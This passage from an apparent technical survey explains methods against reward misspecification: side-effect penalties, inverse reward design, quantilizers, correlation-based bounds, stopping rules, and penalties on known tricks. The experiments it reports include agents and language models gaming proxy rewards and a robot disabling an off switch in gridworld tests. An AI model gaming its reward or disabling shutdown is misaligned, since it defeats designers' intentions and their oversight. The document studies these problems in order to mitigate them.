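Krakovna and colleagues also tested whether the robot would disable an off switch that could end its run before it reached the goal. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot did not disable the switch under any of the penalties. When the baseline was instead a world where the robot never acted, it disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses of reachability or attainable utility. It left the switch alone if the penalty also counted gains, probably because disabling the switch increases what the robot can do later. But penalizing gains also discourages improvements that the designer would welcome.

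Attainable utility preservation has been easier to scale up, partly because the auxiliary rewards can be random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes the original work on the method, reports that randomly generated rewards made robots both careful and effective in gridworlds, even though such rewards carry no information about the correct one. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced harder tests in environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow, move and collide by fixed rules. Its creators called side effects a large, unsolved problem and thought that penalties of this kind needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

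*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks with only one randomly generated auxiliary reward. The robot completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. This is encouraging because nobody had to list the patterns that the robot should leave intact. But SafeLife is a simulation in which the whole state of the world is available. A recommender's records may contain clicks and watch-time but nothing about a community's well-being, so an auxiliary reward computed from them might not reflect a decline in well-being at all.

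The strength of the penalty, β, is also hard to choose, since a fixed value may be too weak to prevent harm or so strong that the robot does nothing useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts β while the system runs, using conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques that control how often errors occur. It uses a finite amount of data to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer no longer has to guess β in advance, but a person or another system still has to recognize undesirable outcomes when they occur, and limiting how often they occur does not by itself limit how bad each one is.

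## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

Under all the remedies so far, the robot still maximizes the reward the designer wrote. It could instead treat that reward as evidence and infer which goals would have led the designer to write it. This requires a model of how designers choose rewards.

### Choosing a reward for a limited robot

This approach starts from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). Suppose the designer has a standard for scoring everything a robot does over its lifetime, and the robot may face a range of environments. The best reward is the one that leads the robot to earn the highest average score across those environments. Later papers call the search for this reward the reward design problem.

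Singh and colleagues wanted to explain where animals' rewards come from, so their standard was evolutionary fitness. In one experiment, a simulated agent learned by trial and error in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 possible rewards, the best one penalized thirst as well as hunger, and it did much better over a lifetime of 75,000 steps than any reward that depended on hunger alone. But only a narrow range of penalties for thirst worked. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank so often that it ate too little.

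The best reward for a limited robot may differ from the designer's standard. Drinking is only a means to eating, but rewarding it helps because the agent is slow to discover the connection. A robot that planned perfectly could maximize fitness directly, without a reward for drinking.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) reverse the roles by making the designer the limited one. The designer chooses a proxy that works well in the environments they thought of. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from that choice.

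### A test without lava

In the main example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot behaves well in every test. After deployment, it encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it.

None of Alice's tests contained lava, so a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests as the reward she wrote. Her choice is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. A robot that knows where she tested the reward can infer this.

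Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the argument into a probability model. The true reward of a path is a weighted sum of its attributes, with weights w*. The designer writes a proxy with weights w̃. Let φ(w̃) be the average attribute totals that the robot collects in the training environment when it follows w̃. The designer is more likely to write a proxy the better its results there are by the true reward:

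P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ(w̃)).

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks one of the best proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any weights w are the true ones:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w, before the robot sees the proxy. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v)) over every proxy v the designer could have written.

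In a small example with new numbers, the robot's training environment has a short route of four cells, three of them grass, and a long route of eight dirt cells. Every cell the robot crosses subtracts 1 from its reward. The robot considers six possible true rewards, all equally likely at first. Grass may subtract an extra 0 or 3 per cell, and lava may be worth −100, 0 or +100. The designer could write any of the six as the proxy, and writes the one where grass subtracts an extra 3 and lava is worth 0.

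Under this proxy, the robot takes the long route, which is worth −8. The short route would have been worth −13 if the designer dislikes grass and −4 if grass doesn't matter, so the proxy was a good choice only if the designer dislikes grass. With β = 1, the robot is therefore 98 per cent confident that the designer dislikes grass. But each of the three values for lava still has a probability of one third, because lava made no difference to the route.

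### Computing the normalizing term

The robot needs Z(w) to infer whether the designer dislikes grass. In the example, the long route is worth −8 either way, so exp(β w·φ(w̃)) is the same too. The robot learns about grass only by comparing the proxy's results with what other proxies would have achieved, and Z(w) supplies that comparison.

That comparison is easy with six proxies. When the weights can take any value, Z(w) becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies, and evaluating each proxy requires working out how the robot would behave under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples proxies, plans a path for each, and adds up the results.

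The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the paths the robot could take. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot works out what it would do in the training environment under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. A higher β is therefore equivalent to more demonstrations and makes the robot more confident in the reward it infers.

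### Planning with an uncertain reward

The robot still has to decide how to plan under its uncertainty. Suppose that after deployment it can take a path of four cells, one of them lava, or a detour of ten dirt cells. Under the proxy, the lava path is worth −4 and the detour −10, so a robot that takes the proxy literally crosses the lava. A robot that maximizes expected reward does the same, because the three possible values for lava average to zero. Maximizing expected reward is always equivalent to planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty.

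Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible weights and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. In the worst case the lava path is worth −104, so the robot takes the detour. The robot can look for the worst weights once for the whole path or separately at each step. Searching at each step is more cautious and was much more reliable in practice. A search over the whole path needs one sampled set of weights that gives every kind of terrain a low value, and a small sample may not contain one.

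Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because its results depend on where the scale for each attribute starts. If one option has zero for every attribute, its worst case is zero, and the robot will choose it unless another option is better under every sampled set of weights. Using the initial state as the reference makes an uncertain robot stay where it is. In their tests, the researchers got the best results with the average attribute totals from training, and they attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. Choosing a reference point is much like choosing a baseline for side-effect penalties, and they likewise expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

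### Results in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method by measuring how often the robot entered lava on randomly generated maps that they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava.

In the simplest test, the robot could recognize lava, but the proxy's weight on it was arbitrary. Another test used two sensors that agreed during training. In the test maps, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target, so a proxy that relied on the wrong sensor would send the robot into lava. In both tests, the method substantially reduced how often the robot entered lava. In the sensor test, the robot headed for cells that both sensors identified as the target, because it had no evidence from the training maps that one sensor was more reliable than the other.

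In a harder test, the robot no longer had a lava detector. Each cell produced 50 raw numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still mostly avoided lava, because many rewards that fitted the familiar terrain equally well gave very different values to lava's unusual readings. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The robot's training behaviour then followed the classifier's labels, and a weighted sum of the raw numbers could not easily reproduce that behaviour. The robot had to find weights that matched it and also work out how uncertain those weights were. A robot that took the proxy literally also did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as target.

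These results show only that the inference can work in small simulated worlds. No person wrote any of the rewards, and in the two simpler tests the researchers drew the proxy at random. They had also chosen the best of several planning methods by testing them on the same two kinds of task, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on a new task.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

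A finished proxy shows only what the designer considers best in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys flights. Alice prefers cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, the best one available. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one. Inverse reward design alone would not help much, because her choice of the $7 flight doesn't show how she would compare an overnight flight with a more expensive daytime one.

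Their solution is for the assistant to ask her to choose between two rewards. Suppose both ignore stopovers, and one would lead the assistant to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but if she picks the reward that leads to the $8 flight, the assistant learns how much she dislikes flying overnight. After each answer, it updates its probabilities by inverse reward design. The calculation takes much less computation because Z now covers only the rewards in the question.

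The assistant chooses questions by their expected information gain. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the true reward were known. The designer can answer by choosing from a short list or by setting the weights of one or a few attributes while the others stay fixed.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers, on a choice among 100 flights with 20 attributes and on a navigation task. They measured regret in 100 new environments, where regret is the true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour. Even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, although a single question worked better with a longer list. Choosing the questions by information gain lowered regret considerably further.

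The experiments had no human participants, and the simulated designers made errors at exactly the rate the inference assumed, which real people would not do. The method also can't learn the weight of an attribute that never occurs in the training environment, so if there is no lava there, Alice's answers reveal nothing about how she values it. Mindermann and colleagues suggest choosing the environments as well, so that they contain what the robot needs to ask about.

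### One reward for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same inference to save the designer work. Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their training environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each as a separate piece of evidence about a single true reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

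P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) P(w̃₁ | w) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w).

In tests of the method, thirty participants wrote rewards for a grid world with five environments, and sixty did so for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a table and a vase. They adjusted the reward weights with sliders. On average, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time than writing one reward for all of them, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Participants also rated the process 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use.

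Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the joint rewards, to check whether part of the improvement came from the inference rather than from dividing the task. This lowered the regret from the joint rewards, but separate rewards still did better.

In further grid-world experiments, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7 per cent in time and 43.6 per cent in regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant attributes. When every environment contained all five, participants had to weigh them all against each other each time, so dividing the task helped little. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

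The researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, so the participants did not have to decide what they wanted. The study therefore measured how easily people can translate a known behaviour into weights. Designers who are unsure which behaviour is best may benefit less from the method. Ratner and colleagues also had the robot plan with the average of the inferred rewards, so their version makes rewards easier to write but does not make the robot cautious about lava.

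### What the inference depends on

The prior has to give some probability to the true reward, or to something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain only by amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of these amounts matches what the designer wants, in which case no amount of inference will find the right reward. Mindermann and colleagues observed a failure of this kind. When the true reward depended on combinations of attributes but the robot considered only weighted sums, it became confident but still had high regret. When it also considered combinations, it did well, even though the designer answered questions only about weighted sums. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the prior could represent the uncertainty of designers who could write down their preferences if they had enough time, but with almost none are unsure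 which description is correct. This interpretation doesn't provide the probabilities.

The robot must also be able to represent the relevant attributes. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer no longer has to mention community well-being in the proxy, but the robot must have some measurement that varies with it. Clicks and watch-time may not vary with it. Side-effect penalties have the same problem.

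The robot's confidence depends heavily on β. In the example with two routes, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 lowers the probability that the designer dislikes grass from 98 to 61 per cent. The model of the designer also assumes that mistakes follow no pattern, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes may be systematic. This matters especially when a designer writes several rewards. If she forgets the same thing in all five environments, she has made one mistake, but the formula counts it as five independent pieces of evidence. The robot also has to know which environments the designer considered. If Alice had tested her reward near lava and liked the result, the robot should infer something quite different from the same proxy.

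Even if all these assumptions hold, the robot may be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain would avoid not only lava but also a giant pot of gold. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes the same trade-off for language models. Some pessimism about the reward prevents overestimates, but too much makes training exclude good policies.

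In the recommender example, the result depends on how much the robot thinks the omitted features could matter. Suppose the proxy is again revenue plus engagement quality, and the robot thinks the weights on diversity and well-being could each be anything from 0 to m, when both are actually 1. It starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and maximizes its worst-case improvement. Since it can raise revenue and engagement quality only by lowering diversity and well-being, the worst case is always that both weights equal m. The robot therefore ends up in the same state as it would with a side-effect penalty of strength m, which is the best state if m is 1 and the starting state if m is 7 or more.

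Evidence can reduce this excess caution. Suppose the designer had watched the robot move from the start to (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) in a test and kept the proxy. With any weight above about 3.4, that move would have been a loss, and the designer would have done better to keep the robot still. The robot can therefore treat such weights as unlikely. A penalty for side effects leaves the designer to guess its strength, whereas here a test helps to set it. (These are new calculations with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.)

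The limit on how much a designer can communicate still applies when the robot infers what the designer wants from the written reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* allows the robot to build its proxy from the designer's message in any way. Worst-case planning is one such way, because it scores every path by a fixed rule that the robot derives from the written reward. The paper's bound on the number of bits therefore still applies where its assumptions hold. Inference does give the robot a better default for everything the message leaves open.

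### Language models

Research on language models has so far used the idea behind inverse reward design more than its algorithm. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats a written rubric as a single estimate of the criteria its author had in mind. A model exploits the rubric when it satisfies the wording but not the intention. The survey suggests optimizing across several plausible versions of the rubric. This resembles planning with several possible rewards, but the survey presents it as a research direction, not a tested method.

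Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, has a language model repair its own rubric. The model writes an answer, explains why the answer is good according to the rubric, rewrites the rubric to fit what the user seems to want, and then answers again under the new rubric. Gallego tested five models on 48 creative-writing tasks each, with rubrics that awarded a perfect score for including an arbitrary word. The word appeared in 59 per cent of answers before the repair and 3.2 per cent after it, and another model rated the later answers as good as the first ones or better. Telling the models not to exploit the rubric, without repairing it, left the figure at about 42 per cent. In a smaller test with two coding agents and eight tasks each, the repair eliminated the problem.

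However, the planted flaw was unusually easy to spot because a demand for an irrelevant word stands out in a rubric about film reviews. The model only had to delete the demand, which would not fix an omission like Alice's. Gallego's method also produces a single corrected rubric that doesn't record which parts remain uncertain, so the model has no particular reason to be careful about those parts.

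Language models may be more useful for supplying the attributes and priors that the original method lacked. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model compares a person's demonstration with what the robot would do under its current reward, and suggests which attribute is missing. For a robot that waters plants, that might be the height of the watering can above the plant. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses a language model to identify which attributes a person's remark concerns and how their weights should change, and the robot combines this with its existing estimate. In both systems, the person can draw attention to something the written reward omitted.

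*RDA* (2026) extends the reward design problem to cases where a system, rather than the designer, writes the reward from an instruction such as a text or a video. The system has to infer what the person wants from the instruction, which may be as incomplete as a reward written by hand.

A language model can recognize that lava is dangerous without inferring it from Alice's tests, but it may still walk into lava. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, although they did not test inverse reward design. They gave language models text versions of gridworlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designer wants, but did not describe the goal. The models correctly identified lava from its symbol on the map, but GPT-5-mini sometimes walked into it because it misjudged its own position.

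Telling a model the goal did not guarantee good behaviour either. In one of these worlds, a boat should complete laps but can collect reward by moving back and forth over one tile. Telling one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. A related model trained to reason at length scored 48 without that instruction. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. This raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it, because the models settled on strategies that already earned reward before they found safer ones.

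## Limiting how far the proxy is optimized

A designer who cannot improve the proxy can still limit how far the robot optimizes it. This requires the designer to control how the robot searches as well as what it searches for, but it can provide guarantees that hold even when the designer does not know what the proxy omits.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such robot, the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the trades people might make. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

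Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer picks an action in the top fraction with probability p(a)/q and never picks one outside it. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose c(a) is what an action costs the designer in ways the proxy ignores, and no cost is negative. The expected cost is then at most

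Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a),

which is 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution. The designer does not have to know which actions are costly or why.

In the stock-market example, suppose people would consider 10,000 trading plans, all equally likely, with profits spread evenly from $0 to $1 million. The most profitable plan also causes a crash that does $50 million of damage, which the proxy does not include.

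| Robot | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected damage | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any plan | $500,000 | 0.01% | $5,000 | $495,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | $950,000 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $900,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | $995,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $495,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | $999,500 | 10% | $5 million | −$4 million |
| Maximizer | $1 million | 100% | $50 million | −$49 million |

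A q of 0.1 is the best choice here, but the designer can know this only if they know the expected damage under the trusted distribution. If the ten most profitable plans all caused a crash, the same q would give $450,000, no better than picking a plan at random.

No other robot with the same guarantee scores higher on the proxy. To limit every possible cost to 1/q times its original level, a robot must give each action a probability of at most p(a)/q. Within that limit, it scores highest by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as it can.

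The guarantee is only useful if harmful actions are rare under the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defends this assumption by arguing that people who write a reward may forget some failures, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for conspicuous mistakes, but less so for ones people don't notice, such as a recommender's human editors neglecting community well-being for years.

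The bound also covers only a single choice. If a robot picks from the top half of actions at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The designer can avoid this by having the robot choose a whole plan at once, but then needs a trusted distribution over plans. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an online reference page, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

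### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also start from trusted behaviour, which they call the base policy. They define reward hacking and r-correlated proxies relative to this policy, where r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. Requiring r to be positive excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy's true reward is also a natural threshold for reward hacking, because if the optimized policy earns less true reward, the designer would have done better to use the base policy.

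The guarantee depends on how far the robot's behaviour departs from the base policy. Let μ(s, a) be the share of time the robot spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let μ₀(s, a) be the same share for the base policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a).

Let g be the robot's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of proxy reward under that policy. Measured the same way, the gain in true reward is at least

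(1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues split the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. With both rewards in standard units, the remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in behaviour of size χ² can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

We can apply this bound to a quantilizer that makes one decision, for which χ² is 1/q − 1. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution and the correlation r is 0.9, the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.40 standard deviations at q = 0.5, 0.57 at q = 0.25 and 0.50 at q = 0.1. At q = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 1.86 standard deviations. If r is below about 0.6, the bound doesn't guarantee a gain at any q.

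### States as well as actions

Developers of language models already penalize a model for departing from the original, usually by the KL divergence between the two models' answers. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend that the penalty compare the states the robot reaches as well as its actions, and that it use χ² divergence instead of KL divergence.

Their simulation of insulin dosing shows why the penalty should account for states. The proxy counts the cost of insulin, so the robot learns to give slightly smaller doses. Each dose is close to what the base policy would have given, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on actions alone can almost never guarantee a lower bound on true reward. Penalties on actions and on states are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that act over many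 steps.

The choice of divergence matters most for behaviour that is very rare under the base policy. If the robot makes a situation a thousand times as frequent as it is under that policy, the KL penalty for being there is about 7 (the natural logarithm of a thousand), while the χ² penalty is about a thousand.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on three of the tasks Pan and colleagues had used, on a language model, and on a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. In that gridworld, the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The penalty on states requires an estimate of how much more often the robot reaches each state than the base policy does, which they got from a neural network trained to tell the robot's states from the base policy's. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs for four of the tasks.

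| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty gave lower true reward than the base policy in every task. In the language model task, true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Optimizing with a KL penalty instead raised it to 16.81, and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalty on states and actions gave about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, whose proxy omits political cost, it gave only about a tenth.

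These figures are for the best of several strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues, like Krakovna and colleagues, picked by looking at the true reward.

### An improvement the bound cannot show

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a case where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. The following example uses their numbers for a correlation of 0.5 in an invented scenario. An assistant can answer two thirds of the questions it receives and always declines the rest. Under the base policy, it answers half of the answerable questions at length and half briefly.

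| Response | Share under base policy | Share under new policy | Proxy | True reward | Another possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Short answer | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Declines | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average under base policy | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average under new policy | | | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

If the assistant always answers at length, true reward rises by 0.82 standard deviations. The bound guarantees only that true reward will not fall by more than 0.60 standard deviations.

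The last column, which is not in their paper, shows a reward that also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, but the new policy lowers this reward. A designer who knows only the proxy and the correlation cannot tell which reward is the true one, so no method, even one with a tighter bound, could guarantee a gain from that information alone.

### Training against the worst possible reward

Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning directly. They consider every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy and the same mean and variance under the reference policy. They then train the robot to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For any given policy they can calculate this worst reward exactly, which gives a guaranteed gain of

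r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Unlike the earlier bound, this one subtracts g² within the penalty term, so the penalty applies only to the part of a behaviour change that isn't in the direction of higher proxy reward. For a quantilizer with r = 0.9 and q = 0.25, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.57 to 0.63 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments. Their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and earned a comparable true reward. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations with the proxy. At most correlations, their policies' returns were higher on average and varied less.

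Some of the improvement came from better estimates rather than the new objective. If a robot enters a state that the reference policy never visits, the reward there could be arbitrarily low, so no guarantee applies. Policies trained with the earlier method still entered such states because the network that compares them with the reference policy had not been trained long enough to detect these states. Training that network for longer made the earlier method more robust too. Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories containing these states from their worst-case scores and reported the frequency of those trajectories separately, so the scores do not cover the most dangerous cases. They found no such states in the pandemic and insulin tasks, but warn that the network may have missed them.

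A less cautious version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known attributes. The designer can use it to see which attributes a policy is most likely to sacrifice, then correct the proxy. When the true reward included attributes that were absent in training, this version did worse, while the general version hardly changed. The less cautious version is therefore better suited to proxies with wrong weights than to proxies that omit attributes.

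### Stopping before true reward can fall

Neth's rule of stopping the robot once true utility falls requires the designer to notice the fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule that stops the robot beforehand, using only the proxy, the robot's behaviour and a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

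Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the robot takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space and rises at a constant rate along it. Let θ be the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward.

A robot that raises the proxy as fast as possible starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises too. When the robot reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that face, and each new face turns it further from the proxy's direction. This can make true reward rise and then fall, a pattern that Gao and colleagues measured in language models.

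Suppose the path now makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward points to the other side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the path. The true reward then falls if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The designer can calculate cos φ, because it is the proxy's current rate of increase per unit of distance, as a fraction of its maximum rate. The robot should stop when this fraction drops below sin θ. If θ is 30 degrees, the robot stops when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate, and if θ is 60 degrees, at less than 87 per cent.

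The same argument works for the recommender example because its feasible states form a convex region and both the proxy and true utility are sums. The angle between the proxy, A + B, and true utility, A + B + C + D, is 45 degrees. The table shows new calculations of where the rule stops a robot that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and raises the proxy as fast as it can.

| Angle the designer assumes | Final state (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
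|---|---|---|
| 10° | (6.96, 6.96, 1.23, 1.23) | 16.4 |
| 30° | (6.12, 6.12, 3.54, 3.54) | 19.3 |
| 45° (correct) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 60° | (3.54, 3.54, 6.12, 6.12) | 19.3 |
| 80° | (1.23, 1.23, 6.96, 6.96) | 16.4 |

With the correct angle, the robot stops at the best state, and an error of 15 degrees lowers utility only slightly. But the designer has to measure how far the robot has moved, and that distance includes changes in diversity and well-being. The angle also grows with the number of omitted attributes. If a proxy includes 2 of 20 equally important attributes, the angle is 72 degrees, and the robot has to stop once the proxy's rate of increase falls below 95 per cent of its maximum.

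Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, with proxies that mixed the true reward with an unrelated random one. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. This loss occurs because the robot stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even though most would still rise. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

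Assuming too large an angle only makes the robot stop early, but assuming too small an angle can make the outcome as bad as it would be with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues generated both rewards themselves, so they could calculate the angle instead of guessing it.

This method is closely related to that of Liu and colleagues. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so a high correlation between the proxy and the true reward corresponds to a small θ. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective that finds the policy with the best worst case among all policies, rather than only among those along one path. Like Liu and colleagues' objective, it rewards movement in the proxy's direction and penalizes movement at right angles to it.

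### Penalizing a known trick

If the designer already knows how a robot can cheat the proxy, a penalty on that behaviour can be much more precise. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small world with four pieces of dirt, a bin and a cleaning robot that can carry one piece at a time. The proxy is a sensor's count of the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward is the number of pieces that reach the bin. The robot can also cover dirt with a rug, which raises the proxy count in a single action.

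A robot trained only on the proxy covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for each piece the robot covers and for a piece it is still carrying at the end. In this world, these are the only ways to satisfy the sensor without delivering the dirt, so for every episode

proxy gain = true reward + number of penalized events.

If the designer limits the robot to at most K such events, the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus K. Osei proves this for a strict limit but trains the robot with a fixed penalty, which discourages the events without ruling them out.

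The robot trained with the penalty covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei describes it as free of both tricks, but the reported totals show one penalized event, so it must have ended the episode still carrying a third piece. The penalty alone was not enough, because delivering dirt takes a long sequence of actions that the robot rarely found by chance. Osei therefore added recorded demonstrations of cleaning without the tricks to its training. In an earlier version, newer data eventually overwrote the demonstrations, and true reward fell back towards that of the first robot. The experiment used a single layout, so it does not show whether the robot would clean a different room without the tricks.

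The guarantee is exact only because the designer knows every trick the robot could use. Subtracting the number of penalized events from the proxy gain gives the true reward, so a designer who can list all those events has in effect written down the true reward. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, the sensor would register the cell as clean, no penalty would apply, and the equation would no longer hold. Laidlaw and colleagues raise the same objection to constraints in general, saying that they shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints.

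An alternative is to reduce the reward where it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does this wherever several value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. The paper reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents, though with simulated raters. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is highest. But in the cleaning world, raters who saw only the sensor's readings would all agree that a covered cell was clean, so the robot would keep its full reward for using the rug.

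### Choosing a trusted policy and the strength of restraint

All of these methods except penalties on known tricks require the designer to estimate how wrong the proxy might be, whether as a fraction q, a correlation or an angle. The earlier theorem about limited robots does not provide this estimate. Liu and colleagues chose the correlation r without looking at the true reward, by picking the value with the best worst-case return. But that return depends on r, because assuming a higher correlation rules out some of the worst rewards. They acknowledge there is no principled way to choose r yet.

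Correlation has a practical advantage because it depends only on situations that the base policy produces. A designer can therefore estimate it by asking people to rate a sample of ordinary behaviour before the robot optimizes anything. This reveals common faults but can miss rare ones. In the stock-market example, the correlation between profit and the true result is about 0.49, because the single crash is so damaging. But if experts assess 1,000 randomly chosen plans, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them causes a crash. In that case, profit matches the true result in every assessed plan, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

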